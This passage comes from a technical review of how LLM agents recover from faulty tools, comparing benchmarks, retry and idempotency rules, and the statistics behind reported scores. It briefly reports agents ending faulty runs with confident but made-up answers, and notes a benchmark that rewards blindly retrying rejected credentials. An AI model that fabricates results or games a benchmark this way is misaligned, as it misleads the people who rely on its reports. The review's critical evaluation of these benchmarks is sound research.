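The test breaks only the first call and gives full credit for a correct call on the next turn, so an agent that always repeated a correct first call would earn full marks, even after a rejected password. The same agent would break Vuddanti and colleagues' recovery rules, which require an agent to stop and report the problem if a service rejects its credentials, because trying again won't change them.

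### Looking up a remedy

For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti and colleagues cut ToolBench trajectories off at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery. They then trained four models to imitate the resulting trajectories, giving extra weight to the recovery steps. During testing, the system compared each error with a collection of more than 55 known failures and followed the remedy for the closest match.

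Without this lookup, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 48.6% of failures instead of 79.8%. That is better than the untrained model's 21.8%, but worse than the 63.4% achieved by an alternative that required no recovery training. In that alternative, a second model, called a critic, checked each response for errors and used a list of prepared remedies to choose what to do next. The order was the same for all four models, so access to a good list of remedies seems to have mattered at least as much as the training.

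GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the high scores may partly reflect how well the trained models matched GPT-5's criteria for a good recovery. The test also mixed clean and faulty tasks, so worse performance on clean tasks could have gone unnoticed.

### Do the gains carry over to unseen faults?

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on AgentNoiseBench, whose faults closely resemble the ones in training, so their results don't show whether it can handle unfamiliar faults. The results may not even show that it can handle familiar faults in new tasks, which is an easier test, because the paper is inconsistent about the training tasks. Its main text describes newly generated tasks, but an appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks AgentNoiseBench is based on.

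*Bench2Robust* kept its training and test tasks separate but used the same nine faults in both. When the researchers moved the trained agent from retail to other domains without adding memory, its advantage over the untrained model shrank from 6.3 points to 2.7 on airline tasks, 1.5 on function calling and 0.9 on telecom. The function-calling gain is three tasks out of 200, so it could easily be due to chance.

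Vuddanti and colleagues report that their system keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it hasn't seen. They also tested it on new errors, but 11 of the 12 scores the paper discusses for that test are identical to those in its main results, which came from familiar errors. The paper may have repeated the wrong figures, since it would be a remarkable coincidence for the system to get the same scores on new errors.

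The best evidence on whether training carries over to unseen faults comes from Zhou and colleagues, who withheld whole categories of fault from training. The improvement on runtime errors is one example. In another experiment, they trained a model on altered text and duplicate tools, then tested it with misleading information about tools' costs and response times. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the model trained on clean tasks. Including the misleading information in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. A little over a third of the gain therefore carried over to the unseen fault, and the rest required training on that fault.

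This partial transfer makes sense if training mostly teaches an agent to keep trying. Persistence helps with many new faults, but not with silent ones, which give the agent no sign that a call failed, or with those that call for stopping.

### Critics, retry limits and safe payments

Developers can also add external checks to an agent without retraining it. *Bench2Robust* mentions ToolCritic, a 2025 system that uses a separate critic to correct errors. In the refund task, a critic given the customer's request, the order and the proposed call could detect the swapped currencies. It couldn't detect that 1.09 is Friday's rate, because it has the same evidence as the agent.

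False alarms limit how often a critic is worth using. If 5% of calls are wrong, and a critic catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of correct calls, then about 70% of its alarms are false:

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.70

A false alarm about a rate lookup adds one more call, while one about a refund may take up an employee's time or delay the customer's money. That may still be worthwhile if the refund is large.

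Software can handle many explicit errors with fixed rules. Vuddanti and colleagues recommend repairing the call after a "bad request" error, stopping if the agent lacks permission, and retrying after a server error with progressively longer waits. If the server error persists after three or four attempts, the agent should stop and report it. This limit prevents an endless loop when the fault is permanent and misses few recoveries when it is temporary. For example, if each retry independently has a 50% chance of working, at least one of three retries will succeed 87.5% of the time, and a fourth adds only about six percentage points.

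Retry rules need an exception for actions such as payments. The memory in *Bench2Robust* includes a rule to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. This is safe in that simulation because a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect. At the shop, a payment could go through even though the call returned an error, and retrying it could pay the customer twice.

A safer solution is to make the refund idempotent, so that repeating the same request has no further effect. The shop's software creates an identifier for the refund and sends it with every attempt. If the payment service has already processed that identifier, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The software should create the identifier once and reuse it, because if the model wrote a new one for each attempt, the service would pay again on every retry. The service should also reject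 a known identifier that arrives with a different amount. Idempotency prevents a second payment, but it doesn't correct an error in the first. If the agent mistakenly used today's rate in the first request, the service will confirm the same wrong refund of 92.00 dollars on every retry.

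## How far the stress tests can be trusted

ToolRobustBench, ToolBench-X and AgentNoiseBench all test agents with faulty tools, but their results differ on which fault does the most damage, so they don't settle what a developer should fix first. ToolRobustBench found faulty tool output the hardest for agents, with an average success rate of 0.455. ToolBench-X found invocation errors the hardest, at 0.260, and output drift the easiest, at 0.581. AgentNoiseBench found execution failures the most damaging.

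### Similar labels for different faults

Much of the disagreement comes from the labels. The table below sorts the faults by what would happen in the refund task. The figures are average success rates, and those for AgentNoiseBench come from its retail tasks.

| What happens | ToolRobustBench | ToolBench-X | AgentNoiseBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate arrives in a new format | Structure noise: 0.460 | Output drift: 0.581 | No such category |
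| The rate is missing from the response | Evidence loss: 0.142 | No separate category | Incomplete response: 0.388 |
| The rate is wrong, or two rates disagree | Corruption and competing evidence: about 0.61 | Cross-source conflict: 0.319 | Erroneous output: 0.477 |
| The service fails | Availability failure and unclear feedback: about 0.80 | Execution failure: 0.326 | Execution failure: 0.317 |
| Software drops the date on its way to the tool | No such category | Invocation error: 0.260 | No such category |

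Output drift changes only the form of a value, while evidence loss removes information, sometimes including the value itself. ToolBench-X's invocation errors happen outside the model, so a low score on them is consistent with good results on choosing tools and arguments.

The largest gap in the table is for failed services, because the benchmarks test different things. In ToolRobustBench, the agent has a single call in which to classify the failure and decide which result to keep, while in the other two benchmarks it has to finish the whole task despite the failure.

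The results still conflict on format changes, which were among the harder output faults in ToolRobustBench but the easiest hazard in ToolBench-X. A likely reason is that ToolBench-X requires a single value, such as an amount or a date, whereas ToolRobustBench can require a complete record with several fields.

The weakest stage also depends on the models and tasks. In 1,980 tests, *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found that most problems arose when the agent initialised a tool. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed this way in 89% of cases, but the 32-billion-parameter version and GPT-4.1 never did. In AgentNoiseBench's in-store tasks, incomplete responses hurt performance more than execution failures did for 13 of 16 models.

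### Tasks that no agent could finish

A benchmark overstates instability if its faults remove every route to the answer. This affects ToolRobustBench's heavy evidence-loss cases, only 35% of which Zheng and colleagues' annotator found at least partly recoverable. The four output subtypes have equal numbers of cases, so the average without evidence loss is

(4 × 0.455 − 0.142) / 3 ≈ 0.56

This correction is generous, because most of the light and medium cases were recoverable. Removing only the heavy evidence-loss cases gives about 0.50. With either correction, faulty output remains the hardest of the four families.

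Zheng and colleagues argue that unrecoverable tasks don't explain the low scores, citing the annotator's overall rate of 68.3%. That average includes the light cases, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for the heavy ones. However, the annotator saw only the altered response, while the models could also read the user's request, which may contain some of the missing details. The 35% may therefore be too low, and it is uncertain anyway because it is based on only 20 cases.

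Tian and colleagues used a stricter check. For each of 1,250 candidate tasks, software followed a planned recovery path through the faulty tools and compared the result with the correct answer. The path worked for 1,142 candidates, and the researchers revised, regenerated or removed the rest. This shows that a path exists for someone who already knows the fault, but not that an agent could find it within ten rounds and with one retry per failed tool, the limits for an agent without a hint. In the hint experiment, GPT-5.4-Mini solved 84% of the sampled tasks, so an agent that knew what was wrong could solve most of them.

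Wang and colleagues also require their altered tasks to be solvable, but their description of the method doesn't explain how they tested this.

### What 212 tasks can show

In Xiong and colleagues' documentation test, GPT-4o completed 64.9% of 212 queries with full documentation and 62.4% with none. A different set of 212 similar queries would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

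SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.649 × 0.351 / 212) ≈ 0.033

A single score therefore has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 6.4 points either way. If the two scores came from separate sets of queries, their difference would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, nearly twice the 2.5-point drop.

But GPT-4o attempted the same queries both times, so a paired test would be more informative. It ignores the queries with the same result in both conditions and looks only at those that changed. If b queries succeeded only with documentation and c succeeded only without it, then

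drop = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

A drop of 2.5 points is about five queries. Two very different sets of results could produce it.

| Succeeded only with documentation | Succeeded only without | Standard error of the drop | Chance of a difference this large if documentation had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 points | 6% |
| 25 | 20 | 3.2 points | 55% |

Even in the first case, GPT-4o's drop narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, so it is weak evidence whichever case is true. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't run the paired test.

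The evidence is stronger when the models are taken together, because all nine did worse without documentation. If documentation made no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance of nine drops would be 1 in 512. But the results aren't independent, because a few queries that are very hard without documentation could lower all nine scores. The study is good evidence that missing documentation does some harm on these queries, but not of how much it harms any particular model.

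ToolRobustBench has 15,456 records, but they come from only 48 starting tasks. Each model attempted 576 cases with faulty output, 12 altered versions of each task. The standard error for a score of 0.455 is between 2.1 points (if all 576 cases were independent) and 7.2 points (if the versions of a task always succeeded or failed together). The gap between faulty output and a changed interface (0.455 against 0.918) is far too large to be due to chance, but the overall gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-Plus (0.712 against 0.706) could easily be due to chance.

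Models with close scores can also rank in a different order on different benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ToolRobustBench (0.766 against 0.749) but lower on ToolBench-X (0.410 against 0.425).

### Errors in the scoring

Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and GPT-4o was also one of the agents. Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes. If it recognises a share s of successes and a share t of failures, then

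measured drop = (s + t − 1) × true drop

With both shares at 90%, a true drop of 5 points appears as 4. The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate with and without the fault. If the judge misses made-up exchange rates more often than other mistakes, the measured drop will be even smaller.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) takes the majority vote of a rule-based program and two language-model judges. If the three were independent and each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 97% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because language models often make the same mistakes.

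Programs that compare answers with a fixed target also make errors. Zheng and colleagues had people check 140 of ToolRobustBench's records. After excluding the unclear ones, the researchers had 86 left for comparing judgments of task success, and the program and the human disagreed on nine. They note that they deliberately included many difficult cases, so the disagreement rate for the full benchmark may be lower.

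In ToolBench-X, Tian and colleagues found that the scoring program agreed with human judgment on 97 of 100 tasks. However, the paper gives two scoring rules. In the main text, a response passes if it contains the correct answer, but in the appendix it must match the answer exactly. An agent that answers "88.00 USD" when the target is "88.00" would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. This matters most for output drift, where tools often add units to their values.

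AgentNoiseBench's detailed tables have more serious problems. In the airline tests, the scores for misleading tool responses and for ambiguous user requests are identical for 15 of 16 models, and differ by 0.1 for the other. These are unrelated kinds of noise, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. Qwen3-Max's delivery score without noise is 27.0% in one table and 47.5% in another, so its score of 19.8% with execution failures could be a drop of either 7 or 28 points.

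### Faults made for the test

Wang and colleagues tuned their noise against o3, so their average drop of 20.8% estimates the effect of faults selected to be harmful. Ordinary faults of the same kinds may do less damage.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses more realistic system faults, such as denied permissions, truncated query results and locked databases. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of runs with faults ended in a confident but made-up answer. That share reached 38% when a tool returned partial data, but agents mostly admitted failure after outright denials.

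This is compatible with AgentNoiseBench's finding that execution failures are the worst, because an honest refusal and a made-up answer lower the success rate equally. In the refund task, a partial response is more likely than an outage to cause a wrong refund, even though an outage may prevent more refunds.

How an error is presented to the agent also affects recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which error messages that named the allowed alternatives raised one model's repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks. Google's agent software has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance. A finished product may therefore handle explicit errors better than the same model does in a benchmark.

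Researchers can avoid artificial faults by using live services. *Same Error, Different Recovery* mentions MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs on production servers with real rate limits and schema mismatches. But a fault on a live server may disappear before the next model is tested. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using local tools. They expect their general findings to apply to live services, but consider the exact success rates specific to their setup.

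ToolRobustBench's single-call tasks could bias its results either way. The agent can't get, for example, an exchange rate from a second service, so it may look less stable than it would be in practice. But the tasks also hide any instability caused by errors spreading to later calls.

Xiong and colleagues defend their reliance on ToolBench by citing its variety, and argue that incomplete documentation, hallucinated calls and hostile responses can affect any agent with tools. These are good reasons to expect the same problems elsewhere, but not performance drops of the same size.

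### Newer models

Even the newer benchmarks mostly stop at models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, whose prompt injection results appeared earlier, are newer than any of these models.

Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of how stability changes between versions. The figures are relative drops under tool noise on τ²-bench, calculated from their main table.

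| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with thinking | 33% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, without thinking | 37% | 32% |
| GLM-4.5 and 4.6, with thinking | 30% | 25% |
| GLM-4.5 and 4.6, without thinking | 32% | 35% |

Results improved in three of the four comparisons. Today's models may well be more stable than the ones in these benchmarks, but a developer can't assume so without testing them.

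### How often real tools fail

A large drop matters little if the fault is rare. If a share fⱼ of tasks encounters fault j, which lowers success by dⱼ, and each task has at most one fault, then

expected loss = Σⱼ fⱼ × dⱼ

In AgentNoiseBench's retail tasks, execution failures lowered average success by about 40 points. If such failures affected 1% of a shop's tasks, its overall success rate would fall by 0.4 points, and if they affected 20%, it would fall by 8 points. The three benchmarks estimate the drop but not the share of real tasks affected.

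*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured how often tool calls failed in benchmark runs of agents built on Claude Code. The shell tool failed in 16.6% and 18.5% of calls with two Qwen configurations. The file-editing tool failed in 95.4% of 2,757 calls with one Gemma configuration but 11.7% of 179 calls with another. Such a large difference suggests that most of the editing failures came from how the model used the tool. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often services break down.

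*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, a platform for business software, without planting any faults. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of tool errors. The researchers conclude that the agent generally recovered from individual errors, and that it failed tasks because it couldn't make progress, not because the tools were unreliable.

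This is evidence that explicit tool errors don't cause most failures, at least on that platform. It is much weaker evidence about silent errors, because an error count leaves them out.

A shop can estimate its own rate of silent errors by checking a random sample of apparently successful calls against the order records and a second source of exchange rates. If it finds no errors in n calls, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 calls would therefore suggest a rate below 1%.
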